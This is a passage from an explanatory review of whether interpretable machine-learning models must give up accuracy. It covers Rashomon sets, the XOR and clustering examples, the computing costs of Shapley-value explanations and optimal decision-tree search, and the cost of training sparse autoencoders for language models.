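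This explains why companies might encourage the belief, but people have other reasons to hold it. DARPA had no scoring system to sell when it drew its chart, and the software for boosted trees and random forests is free to download. Many data scientists probably use black boxes because they work well with little effort.

Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter rule would ban a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, and she suggests paying developers a lump sum for models they release to the public. The weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. These reports would provide many of the direct comparisons that benchmarks lack, although a company selling a black box would have little reason to build a good interpretable model for the comparison.

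## When can a simple model match a complex one?

An interpretability constraint only removes candidate models, so it seems provable without any data that the constraint can never improve accuracy. For example, every five-rule list is also a decision tree, and a large enough neural network can reproduce it. The best model in either larger class must therefore be at least as accurate as the best five-rule list.

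Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, put this in the language of learning theory. They do not define interpretability. They assume only that somebody can sort a class of models *H* into interpretable ones, *H*ᵢ, and the rest. If *R*(*h*) is the chance that model *h* gets a new case wrong, then

min *R*(*h*) over *H* ≤ min *R*(*h*) over *H*ᵢ

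This is true however "interpretable" is defined. But it compares the best possible model in each of two classes, and nobody knows which models those are. A lender gets whatever model its training method produces from a limited number of past loans.

### Three sources of error

Dziugaite and colleagues break down a trained model's error in two overlapping ways, which combine roughly into three parts:

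- **Approximation error** is the error rate of the best model in the class.
- **Estimation error** is the extra error that arises because the training cases are only a sample, so the model that fits them best may not be the best one for new cases.
- **Optimisation error** is the extra error that arises when the training method fails to find the model that fits the training cases best.

An interpretability constraint can raise approximation error but never lower it. It usually lowers estimation error, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to fit accidents in the data. It often raises optimisation error, since good short lists are hard to find. Invented figures for a rule list and a network show how the balance can change with the amount of data:

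| | Rule list, 1,000 loans | Network, 1,000 loans | Rule list, 100,000 loans | Network, 100,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 26.0% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 24.0% |
| Estimation error | 1.0% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Optimisation error | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| **Total error** | **27.5%** | **29.2%** | **26.6%** | **24.7%** |

The rule list predicts better than the network when both are trained on 1,000 loans, although a better network exists in principle. Training on 100,000 loans removes almost all of the network's extra estimation error, so the network then predicts better.

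The table follows a standard result, used by Dziugaite and colleagues, that estimation error is at most a multiple of √(*C*/*m*). Here *m* is the number of training cases and *C* is the capacity of the class, a measure of how many different patterns its models can fit. A hundred times as much data makes this limit ten times smaller.

The limit shrinks faster, in proportion to *C*/*m*, when the class contains a model that makes almost no mistakes. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, the network's class has a capacity of 100 and the rule list's has a capacity of 10. If only the network's class contains a nearly perfect model, then, ignoring constants, its limit is about 100/10,000, or 1%, and the rule list's is about √(10/10,000), or 3%. On a task with clear right answers, a larger class may therefore have lower estimation error too.

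A constraint can also make a good model harder to find, even when one exists that satisfies it. Suppose a lender refuses loans for any of three reasons, each a combination of yes-or-no facts, such as "missed a payment and has high debts". Computer scientists have shown that no fast algorithm can reliably learn a rule in this readable form, unless a widely held conjecture is false. A fast algorithm does exist if the rule can instead be expressed as a long series of checks, each passed when at least one of three facts is true. With 23 facts and their opposites, there are 46³, or 97,336, checks to choose from. The long version can make the same decisions as the short one, but a person would struggle to read it.

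### A gap that more data cannot close

Approximation error is the only one of the three that remains with unlimited data and computing. To see how it arises, suppose a lender wants to check an application whenever the applicant's form and her tax record disagree about whether she has a job. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the form lists a job and 0 if not, and define *x*₂ the same way for the tax record. All four combinations are equally common. The lender checks the application when *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ, a pattern logicians call XOR, for "exclusive or".

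| Form (*x*₁) | Tax record (*x*₂) | Check needed? | Best additive fit | Score *x*₁ + *x*₂ | Score with a pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

An additive model, such as a GAM without pair terms, cannot represent this pattern. Among applications with the same entry on the form, half need a check, and the same is true among applications with the same entry in the tax record, so neither feature helps on its own. If we fit the model by least squares, which minimises the average squared error, it predicts 0.5 for every application.

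A different additive score can classify three of the four combinations correctly. For example, *x*₁ + *x*₂ with a cut-off of 0.5 fails only when both documents list a job. No additive score can do better. For any such score *s*,

*s*(0,0) + *s*(1,1) = *s*(0,1) + *s*(1,0)

because both sides add up the same contributions. To get all four right, both scores on the right-hand side would have to be above the cut-off and neither score on the left could be, so the two sums could not be equal.

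Adding one pair term gives *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂, which is correct every time. The 25-point gap is therefore inherent to additive models without pair terms, but relaxing that constraint removes it. An EBM with one pair term has no gap and is nearly as easy to read. A designer could also keep the additive form and add a column that records whether the documents disagree.

A decision tree with two levels also solves the problem, but an algorithm that builds trees one condition at a time may not find that tree. Neither feature reduces the error on its own, so the algorithm may stop before it tries them together. The same 25-point or larger shortfall would then be optimisation error, and a better search would remove it.

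### When there are many good models

In the XOR example, the constraint rules out every good model. Rudin and her colleagues think this is unlikely for many real tabular datasets, because so many different models predict about equally well that some of them are probably simple. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many about equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

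Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class *F* as all the models *f* in *F* for which

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f̂*) + *θ*

Here *L* is the average loss on the training data, *f̂* is the model in *F* with the lowest loss, and *θ* is a tolerance. If the loss is the share of misclassified cases and *θ* is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of *F*.

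Semenova and colleagues begin with a counting argument. They suppose that *F* contains 100,000 models, that 1% of them are within the tolerance on new cases, and that the "simple" models are a random selection from *F*. They calculate that 526 simple models are then enough for a 99% chance that the best of them comes close to the best model in *F*. If only 0.1% are within the tolerance, 5,156 simple models are needed.

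They accept that simple models are not a random selection in practice, so they prove another theorem that replaces the randomness assumption with two conditions. Every good model must have a simple model within some distance *δ*, and a small change to a model must change its loss only slightly. If the Rashomon set has room for, for example, four separate balls of radius *δ*, it must contain at least four simple models, one in each ball.

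The proof is sound, but it assumes that every good model has a simple neighbour, which is much of what a lender wants to find out. In the XOR example, no additive model is close to the perfect one, so the theorem does not apply. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the methods and data used in practice.

They therefore looked for supporting evidence in 38 tabular datasets. On each one they trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to boosted trees, and estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees seven levels deep. Wherever the ratio was large, all five kinds performed within about 5 percentage points of one another, but they sometimes performed equally well when the ratio was small too. Based on this correlation, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, running several standard algorithms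 first, because if they perform similarly, a simple model may do as well. This is a quick way to decide whether to search for a simple model, but it cannot guarantee that the search will succeed.

Two of the numbers limit what we can conclude from the experiment about the performance gap. A difference of 5 points is more than twice the gap that *TIP* measured on the FICO loans, so a model could count as "similar" here and still be noticeably worse. The ratios that counted as large were also tiny, at around 10⁻³⁷%. If simple models were a random selection, there would have to be about 5 × 10³⁹ of them for a 99% chance of including a good one, but there are only about 10²⁰ lists of five rules when each rule is chosen from 10,000 possible conditions. Semenova and colleagues note that the ratio can look artificially small if the class includes too many useless models. Even so, the number of good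 models cannot fully explain why a short list matches a black box, and short lists must also be much better than random picks.

### How noise makes room for simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that a tabular dataset can have many good models because the outcomes are partly random. For example, whether a borrower repays may depend on whether she loses her job next year, which can't be predicted from her application.

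A little algebra shows why noise brings models closer together. Suppose a fraction *ρ* of the outcomes flip at random. A model that used to be wrong on a share *e* of cases is now wrong on

*ρ* + (1 − 2*ρ*)*e*

so the difference between any two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*ρ*. If 20% of outcomes flip, a model that was 1.5 points behind the best is now only 0.9 points behind. With a tolerance of one point, it joins the Rashomon set.

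Semenova and colleagues trace a longer route, which includes the decisions of the analyst who builds the model. The support for each step varies:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Noise makes a model's loss vary more from case to case. | Proof for several kinds of noise in the outcomes |
| This makes performance in training a worse guide to performance on new cases. | Proof that an upper limit on the difference rises, although the difference itself need not |
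| The analyst notices and switches to a simpler class of models. | Simulations on four datasets, in which the best tree depth fell as noise rose |
| A larger share of the models in the simpler class are good. | Proof for decision trees under certain assumptions, and calculations on 19 datasets |
| An even simpler good model probably exists. | The 2019 argument, with its unverified conditions |

Researchers flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted every good decision tree of up to four levels. On average, the more outcomes they flipped, the more good trees they found. Before any flipping, the COMPAS and FICO data, which were naturally noisy, had more good trees than cleaner datasets. The researchers concede that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets (sets of good models) comes mostly from experiments rather than tight proofs.

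They nevertheless conclude that it is a "false premise" that black boxes are likely to be more accurate for high-stakes decisions. Noise alone cannot support that conclusion. If we flip 20% of the outcomes in the XOR example, the accuracy of the model with a pair term falls from 100% to 80%, and that of the best additive model falls from 75% to 65%. The gap only shrinks from 25 points to 15. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states explicitly that there must be enough noise and that the simpler functions must also be able to represent the complex ones well enough.

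### Tasks with clear right answers

When people label photographs of birds and cars, they rarely disagree, so noise gives little reason to expect a simple model that works. Semenova and colleagues prove a limit on how much good models can differ in such cases. If the best model's error rate is *L* and the tolerance is *θ*, two good models disagree on average about at most

2(*L* + *θ*)(1 − *L* − *θ*) + 2*θ*

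of the cases. With a tolerance of one point, this is about 45% when the best model is wrong 30% of the time, but only 6% when it is wrong 1% of the time. A simple model for the cleaner task would have to make nearly the same decisions as the black box.

Crook and colleagues argue that simple models probably cannot match complex ones on images and language. For decades, engineers designed features for these tasks by hand, with poor results. Deep networks that learned their own features then performed better, even on tasks that almost every person can do. People can recognise a face, but they can't express how as a rule about pixels. Decades of failure are good evidence of a lasting gap, but they do not prove that it is inherent, because engineers may not have found the right features.

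Crook and colleagues also criticise the Rashomon argument. They think Rudin has not justified the assumptions that Rashomon sets are usually large and that large ones contain simple models. The 2019 theorems partly address this by giving conditions under which a large set must contain simple models, but the supporting experiments used only tabular data. Another objection is that a decision tree might match a network on images only by growing too large to read. Knowing that a good simple model exists also does not help an engineer who cannot find it in the time available, so Crook and colleagues include development time in their definition of the trade-off. Under this definition, more performance means less explainability when development time is fixed, but a team with more time may improve both.

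The Rashomon effect also occurs among large networks, where it complicates post-hoc explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes just one of many equally good networks, and another training run could have produced one that works quite differently inside. It proposes restricting the choice during training so that the resulting network is readable. That network may still be very large, so the approach does not require reducing language to a short list of rules.

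### A proved price for clustering

Mathematicians have calculated almost exactly how much one interpretability constraint can worsen results, though for clustering rather than prediction. Clustering sorts cases into *k* groups of similar members, without any outcomes to learn from. *k*-medians clustering gives each group a centre and tries to minimise the total distance between the cases and their centres, adding up the differences on every feature. Dasgupta, Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, asked how much this total rises if the groups must come from a small threshold tree, which has one leaf per group and compares a single feature with a cut-off at each branch.

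Suppose 20 customers answer ten yes-or-no questions. Ten customers each answer "yes" to one question, different for each customer, and "no" to the rest. The other ten each answer "no" to one question, also different for each customer, and "yes" to the rest. The natural groups are the mostly-no and mostly-yes customers. Each customer differs from the centre of their group on one answer, for a total of 20 differences.

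A threshold tree with two leaves can split customers on only one question. Whichever question it uses, one mostly-no customer has answered "yes" and one mostly-yes customer has answered "no". These two end up in the wrong group, and each differs from that group's centre on nine answers. The other 18 customers still differ from their centres on one answer each, so the differences total 18 + 18 = 36, or 1.8 times the minimum. As the number of questions customers answer grows, the ratio approaches 2.

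Dasgupta and colleagues proved that a threshold tree never needs to cost more than a multiple of *k* times the minimum for *k*-medians. For *k*-means, which uses squared distances, the limit was a multiple of *k*². They also proved that on some datasets every such tree costs at least a multiple of log *k* times the minimum. Gupta, Pittu, Svensson and Yuan (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, lowered the limit for *k*-medians to

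1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*k* − 1))

times the minimum. This is 2 for two groups, about 3.8 for ten and about 6.2 for a hundred. They also found datasets on which no tree can do much better when *k* is large. For *k*-means the price is steeper, and in the worst case it grows at least in proportion to *k*.

These theorems concern distances rather than mistakes, and the two can differ widely, so they don't imply that an interpretable model must predict less accurately. In the example, the tree puts only two of the 20 customers in the wrong group but increases the distance measure by 80%. The theorems also describe the worst possible data, and on other data a threshold tree may not increase that measure at all. As with XOR, how much performance is lost depends on the constraint. A rule that counts the "yes" answers and splits the customers at five would recover the natural groups exactly,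 and anyone could follow it.

### What kind of claim is the trade-off?

Philosophers disagree about whether the trade-off between interpretability and performance is a fact about models, a confusion about words or a problem people can avoid. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz set two conditions for a genuine trade-off. People must face a choice between two goals they cannot achieve together, and the choice must be hard, with neither option better in every relevant way.

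Some writers reject the trade-off because they consider "interpretability" too vague to weigh against accuracy until somebody replaces it with specific properties of a model. Others doubt that interpretability has practical benefits, citing experiments such as those by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which seeing a model's formula did not improve people's decisions. If interpretability has no benefit, nobody should give up accuracy for it. Grote and Buchholz do not think the experiments justify that conclusion, partly because the participants were new to the model and might have done better with practice.

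Grote and Buchholz assume that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy exists but say they know of no proof. They contrast it with a trade-off between two statistical definitions of fairness, which other researchers have proved incompatible. The XOR example and the clustering theorems suggest that a general proof is missing because a proof needs a defined constraint. Once the constraint and the data are specified, a proof can take a few lines. Grote and Buchholz also list Dziugaite and colleagues among those who take the trade-off for granted, although Dziugaite and colleagues' paper shows that a constraint can lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged.

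*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) says a trade-off arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one, and measures it by the accuracy lost by insisting on interpretability. Whether a trade-off exists is then an empirical question, the same one raised by Rashomon sets, and the answer can differ between datasets. It also depends on who decides what is interpretable. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge that their framework, which sorts models into two groups, does not allow for disagreement about this. The framework also does not cover a person who judges a model only after seeing what training produced.

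Grote and Buchholz propose two ways to escape the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. One is to choose data and features that let an interpretable model reach the best available accuracy, as Rudin does with criminal records. The other is to recognise when one goal clearly matters more, which settles which model to use but doesn't make an interpretable model more accurate. Their example is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its predictions are hypotheses for scientists to test in the laboratory, so for now accuracy matters more than understanding how the network reached them.

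Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, make a similar case for astronomy. Telescopes collect data on black holes faster than researchers can analyse it, and machine learning could speed up the work. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable without understanding how it works, provided that they can check the results independently with other methods. They see little need for interpretable methods in those conditions. A lender is in a weaker position because it can check its model's predictions only for the applicants it approved, and never finds out whether those it refused would have repaid.

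## How much computing do explanations and optimal simple models need?

A lender that uses a neural network and explains its decisions afterwards needs extra computing each time an applicant asks for a reason. Methods such as LIME and SHAP test the network on altered inputs, so one explanation may take thousands of runs, compared with one run for a prediction. A short decision tree needs no separate explanation, but finding the best tree can take a long search.

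### How many runs a Shapley value takes

A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over every possible order of adding a model's features. Twenty features have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, but the model needs to run only once for each set of features, whatever order they were added in. Each feature is either in a set or out of it, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets, and each additional feature doubles that number.

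The 23 facts in the FICO data can form 8,388,608 sets. With 100 comparison cases to fill in the missing facts, the network has to run about 839 million times. If each run takes 8.4 million operations, a machine that does a trillion operations per second would need about 8 microseconds to make a prediction and about two hours to explain it exactly.

### Estimates that need fewer runs

In practice, software estimates Shapley values from a sample of orders. Each order takes about *M* runs and measures every feature's effect once, so *T* orders take about *T* × *M* runs. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026), which uses the same method to value training cases, notes that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*. For the FICO facts, 1,000 orders take 23,000 runs per comparison case, and halving the error takes four times as many, or 92,000. A truncated version saves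 runs by stopping partway through an order once the result has settled and counting the remaining effects as zero, but this introduces a bias that averaging more orders cannot remove.

Lundberg and Lee reduce the number of runs with Kernel SHAP, which estimates all the attributions together. Like LIME, it fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on altered inputs. The difference is in how much each altered input counts. If it keeps *s* of the *M* features, and there are *C* sets of that size, its weight is

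(*M* − 1) / (*C* × *s* × (*M* − *s*))

Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights, a fit to every possible set gives the exact Shapley values. With 23 facts, a set of one fact gets about 350,000 times the weight of a set of 11. Only 46 sets contain or leave out exactly one fact, so it makes sense to run those first.

The computing LIME needs is the number of altered copies times the computing needed for one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by Inception, Google's image classifier, took about ten minutes. Hardware has become much faster since 2016, but this speeds up predictions and explanations alike, so 5,000 copies still need 5,000 times as much computing as one prediction.

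Gradient methods need much less computing because they use the network's internal calculations. A backward pass computes the gradient for every part of the input at once, so plain gradients take one run forward and one backward, whether the input has 23 facts or a million pixels. Integrated Gradients repeats this at each step between a blank input and the real one, so 50 steps take 50 runs in each direction. These methods do not work on decision trees, whose output jumps instead of changing gradually, or on models that the user can only query.

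### Newer approximations

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, calculate how many runs are enough for a given accuracy. To keep the combined error of all the attributions below *ε* with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, their method needs a number of runs proportional to

(*M*/*ε*²) × log(1/*δ*)

The number of runs therefore grows in proportion to the number of features instead of doubling with each one. Halving the permitted error quadruples the runs, but cutting the chance of exceeding it from 5% to 0.25% only doubles them.

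Another approach is to choose each run based on earlier results. *ShaplEIG* (2026) treats this choice as a problem of experimental design. The software fits a statistical model to the outputs so far, then picks the set of features expected to be most informative. This is useful when each run needs a lot of computing, but refitting the statistical model after every run also takes time.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and Thies, 2026) reduces the computing needed for the refitting. Shapley values depend only on differences between the predictions for opposite sets of features, where one set contains exactly the features that the other leaves out. In network A, for example, the predicted risk was 40% with high debt and three applications, 10% with neither, 20% with the debt alone and 14% with the applications alone. The debt's attribution is [(40 − 10) + (20 − 14)] / 2, or 18 points. If the software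 treats each pair of opposite sets as one observation, it has half as many observations to fit and gets the same estimate, but the network still has to run on both sets.

A lender with many applicants could instead train a second network to predict the attributions. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for agents that learn by trial and error. Exact training targets would take too many runs, so the method uses one random sample for each target, which makes the training steps noisier. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, it performed as well as a version trained with exact targets. Each explanation then takes one run of the second network. But the lender has to retrain that network whenever it changes its model, and, unlike with sampling, extra runs will not correct the network's mistakes.

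### Which models are hard to explain exactly

For some models, exact Shapley values can be computed without going through every set of features. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the features are independent and a model's average output can be computed quickly, its Shapley values can be too.

The average is easy for a decision tree. Suppose 30% of applicants have a late payment and, independently, 40% have high debts. The tree predicts a 50% risk for anyone with a late payment, 30% for anyone else with high debts, and 10% for the rest. The average prediction is

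0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 0.4 × 30% + 0.7 × 0.6 × 10% = 27.6%

The sum has one term per leaf, however many features there are. The algorithm gets Shapley values by repeating the calculation with slightly different probabilities and solving a set of equations. The total work is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The same is true for random forests, boosted trees and linear regression. In linear regression, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

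Exact Shapley values are much harder to compute for logistic regression, although it is one of the simplest models to read. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that the computation is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to certain puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as dividing a list of numbers into two groups with the same total. The difficulty comes from the curve that turns log-odds into a probability. On the log-odds scale, logistic regression is a weighted sum, so a lender can avoid the problem by explaining the log-odds with the shortcut for linear regression. The computation is also #P-hard for neural networks built from the same curve, but changing the scale of the output does not help there because the curve appears in every layer.

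Real features, such as debts and credit scores, are rarely independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing Shapley values exactly is #P-hard, even for trees, if the values must account for the dependence found in a dataset. Lundberg and colleagues had published a fast algorithm for this, TreeSHAP. Van den Broeck and colleagues give an example that it gets wrong, and their proof implies that no correction could make it both exact and fast unless #P-hard problems have fast algorithms, which computer scientists consider very unlikely.

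Changing the definition makes exact values easier to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) studies two variants that fill in the missing features without regard to the known ones. Both take polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and groups of trees that predict numbers, even with some kinds of dependence between features. However, both may run the model on combinations of facts that never occur together in real applicants.

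*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models on other questions an applicant might ask. The models take yes-or-no facts and give a yes-or-no answer. In the table, "fast" means polynomial time.

| Question about a decision | Decision diagrams, including trees | Weighted sum with a cut-off | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
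| Would changing at most *k* facts reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Are these facts enough to settle it? | Fast | Fast | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Could some set of at most *k* facts settle it? | Hard (NP-complete) | Fast | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| With these facts fixed, how many possible applicants would the model approve? | Fast | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

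With a weighted sum, the smallest change that reverses a refusal is easy to find. The lender ranks the facts by how much changing each one would raise the score, then changes the most helpful ones first. In a neural network, the effect of one change can depend on the others, so there may be no better method than trying combinations. This is manageable when there are few facts. There are only 2,047 ways to change up to three of 23 yes-or-no facts, but about 167 million ways if there are 1,000 facts.

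These results support the common view that neural networks are harder to explain, but trees and weighted sums are each easier for a different question, so neither ranks above the other. Computing time here is relative to the size of the model, so a tree with a million leaves counts as easy even though nobody could read it. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends their approach from single decisions to explanations of a whole model.

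### Searching for the best tree

*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons of optimal decision trees with trees built by greedy algorithms, which add one split at a time. The optimal trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate on average, and up to 10 points more accurate on some datasets. A longer search can close this part of the performance gap.

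Finding the best tree is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every dataset. With *k* yes-or-no features, there are *k* possible first splits, and each leaves two smaller groups of cases to divide in the same way. For a tree of *d* levels, a full search may have to consider about (2*k*)*ᵈ* groups. In *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) turn the FICO data into 17 yes-or-no features with a few chosen thresholds, such as whether a score is below 0.65. For a five-level tree, that makes about 45 million groups. Using every threshold that occurs in the data gives 1,407 features and about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ groups.

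Lin and colleagues' algorithm, GOSDT, searches for the tree with the lowest penalty. As in CORELS, the penalty is the share of training cases misclassified plus an amount for the model's size, here *λ* for each leaf. GOSDT uses branch and bound, a search method that rules out many candidates without examining each one. Suppose *λ* is 0.01 and the best tree so far has six leaves and misclassifies 25% of cases, for a penalty of 0.31. GOSDT then considers a half-built tree with four leaves, and its finished leaves already misclassify 28% of all cases. Even if the other leaves made no mistakes, the penalty would be 0.28 + 0.04 = 0.32, so GOSDT can discard this tree and every larger tree that keeps those finished leaves.

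Two other shortcuts make the search smaller:

- **Unavoidable errors:** If ten applicants have identical records and four of them defaulted, any tree will get at least four of the ten wrong. GOSDT adds up such errors in advance, which lets it discard bad trees sooner.
- **Repeated groups:** Splitting on late payments and then on debt produces the same groups of applicants as splitting on debt first. GOSDT recognises the repeated groups and solves each one only once.

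When GOSDT finishes, it has proved that no tree has a lower penalty on the training data. If the user stops it early, it reports how far its best tree could be from the optimum. Separating an inherent performance gap from a contingent one requires this kind of guarantee, although it does not extend to new cases.

GOSDT handles tens of thousands of cases well, but the number of features limits it. In tests with a five-minute limit, its running time grew almost factorially as Lin and colleagues added yes-or-no features. An older program, BinOCT, did not finish any of these tests with trees of up to five levels.

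### Faster searches for trees

Babbar and colleagues found that good trees usually need carefully chosen splits near the top, while splitting greedily near the leaves does little harm. Their algorithm, SPLIT, searches fully over the first few levels and assumes greedy splits below. It can then search for the best subtree under each branch. A faster version, LicketySPLIT, looks only one level ahead at a time.

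On data about bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, GOSDT took about 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and LicketySPLIT about one. Their trees performed similarly on new cases. The faster methods come with no proof that the tree is optimal, but Babbar and colleagues prove that SPLIT can come close to 100% accuracy on some data where a purely greedy algorithm does little better than a coin toss.

SPLIT can also be used to find Rashomon sets of trees. For ten resampled versions of the FICO data, this cut the time from 5,564 seconds to 337. In a check on the FICO data, 528 of the 542 trees it found belonged in the true Rashomon set. On a dataset about HIV, only 243 of 460 did, but nearly all the others missed the limit for membership by no more than 0.01.

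Other researchers have made exact searches faster. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) uses boosted trees to guess which parts of GOSDT's search are worth exploring. On the COMPAS and FICO data, GOSDT with these guesses generally reached a given accuracy sooner than a commercial program for optimal trees. *Branches* (2024) reports a different search that was faster than GOSDT in all but two experiments and sometimes finished when GOSDT ran out of time.

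Optimal decision trees are still difficult to train on large datasets. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) describes a specialised method for continuous features that struggles with trees deeper than three levels. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) gives up the guarantee of an optimal tree and trains eight-level trees on up to 60 million cases. But an eight-level tree can have 256 leaves, which may be too many for anyone to read. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) suggests decision diagrams as a more compact alternative. Their branches can rejoin, so they can express some patterns, such as XOR across many features, that would require an enormous number of leaves in a tree.

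### Reading a large network

Sparse autoencoders bring a large cost before anyone reads the first explanation, because researchers have to train them separately for each layer. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) gives the calculation as

features = *σ*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

rebuilt activations = *W*₂ × features + *b*₂

Here *x* is the list of activations, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of weights, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are lists of constants, and *σ* is a simple function applied to each result. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations while keeping most features at zero.

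With 2,000 activations and 16,000 features, each table holds 32 million weights. Computing the features for one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 64 million operations. Rebuilding the activations from 50 active features takes about 200,000, because the program can skip the features that are zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) calculates that skipping them could cut the computing needed for training by up to a factor of six.

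The total computing also includes running the language model over a huge amount of text to collect its activations. At two bytes per number, storing 2,000 activations from one layer for each of 4 billion tokens takes 16 terabytes. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes a public set of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the two smaller models and selected layers of the largest. Each autoencoder was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, or roughly 22,500 terabytes, and used more than 20% as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its large language model from 2020. The set contains more than 30 million features, and naming them at one minute each would take a person more than 57 years without a break.

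A small autoencoder can be trained on one chip in about a day or less. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports about 24 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, to train an autoencoder on a language model. *SPARC* (2025) reports under 25 minutes on a newer H100 to train one on stored outputs from image and text networks, but notes that producing those outputs took much more computing than the training.

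To measure how much an autoencoder's errors matter, researchers replace the language model's original activations with the rebuilt ones and see how much worse it predicts the next token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* expresses this damage as lost pretraining compute. For example, if the model's loss rises from 2.00 to 2.10, and a model trained with half the compute would also have a loss of 2.10, the damage is equivalent to losing half the pretraining compute. This measure is more informative than the raw rise in loss because a small improvement in a language model can take much more training.

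Developers can avoid this damage by using the original model for predictions and the autoencoder only to interpret it, although the explanation is still incomplete. People can interpret weight-sparse networks without a second network or a rebuilding step, but these networks need much more computing to train.

With newer public sets of autoencoders, more users can avoid training their own. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Gemma Scope 2 covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A new model still needs new autoencoders, or at least a check that the old ones work on it.

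Published reconstruction errors are hard to compare because they depend on which tokens researchers leave out. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope exclude tokens that mark the start or end of a text. Qwen Scope, a set for Alibaba's Qwen models, filters out unusually large activations but does not specify the threshold, so the researchers had to try three.

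### The costs side by side

The table uses the loan data with 23 facts unless it says otherwise. For SHAP, the number of runs is for one comparison case.

| Method | Training or search | One prediction | One explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-level tree, greedy algorithm | Very little | Up to 5 comparisons | No extra runs |
| Five-level tree, GOSDT | About 1,000 seconds on the bicycle data | Up to 5 comparisons | No extra runs |
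| Five-level tree, SPLIT | About 10 seconds on the bicycle data | Up to 5 comparisons | No extra runs |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 115,000 small trees per sample of the data | 23 curve look-ups, plus one per pair term | No extra runs |
| Boosted trees with exact Shapley values, assuming independent features | Training the trees | One pass through every tree | Polynomial time |
| Neural network with plain gradients | Training the network | 1 run | 1 run forward and 1 backward |
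| Neural network with Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | Training the network | 1 run | 50 runs forward and 50 backward |
| Neural network with LIME, 5,000 copies | Training the network | 1 run | 5,000 runs |
| Neural network with sampled Shapley values, 1,000 orders | Training the network | 1 run | About 23,000 runs |
| Neural network with exact Shapley values | Training the network | 1 run | About 8.4 million runs |
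| Neural network with a learned explainer | Training both networks | 1 run | 1 run of the explainer |
| Language model with a sparse autoencoder | Training the model, then 4–16 billion tokens per autoencoder in Gemma Scope | 1 run per token | 1 run per token, plus the autoencoder |

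## How large is the gap for images and sound?

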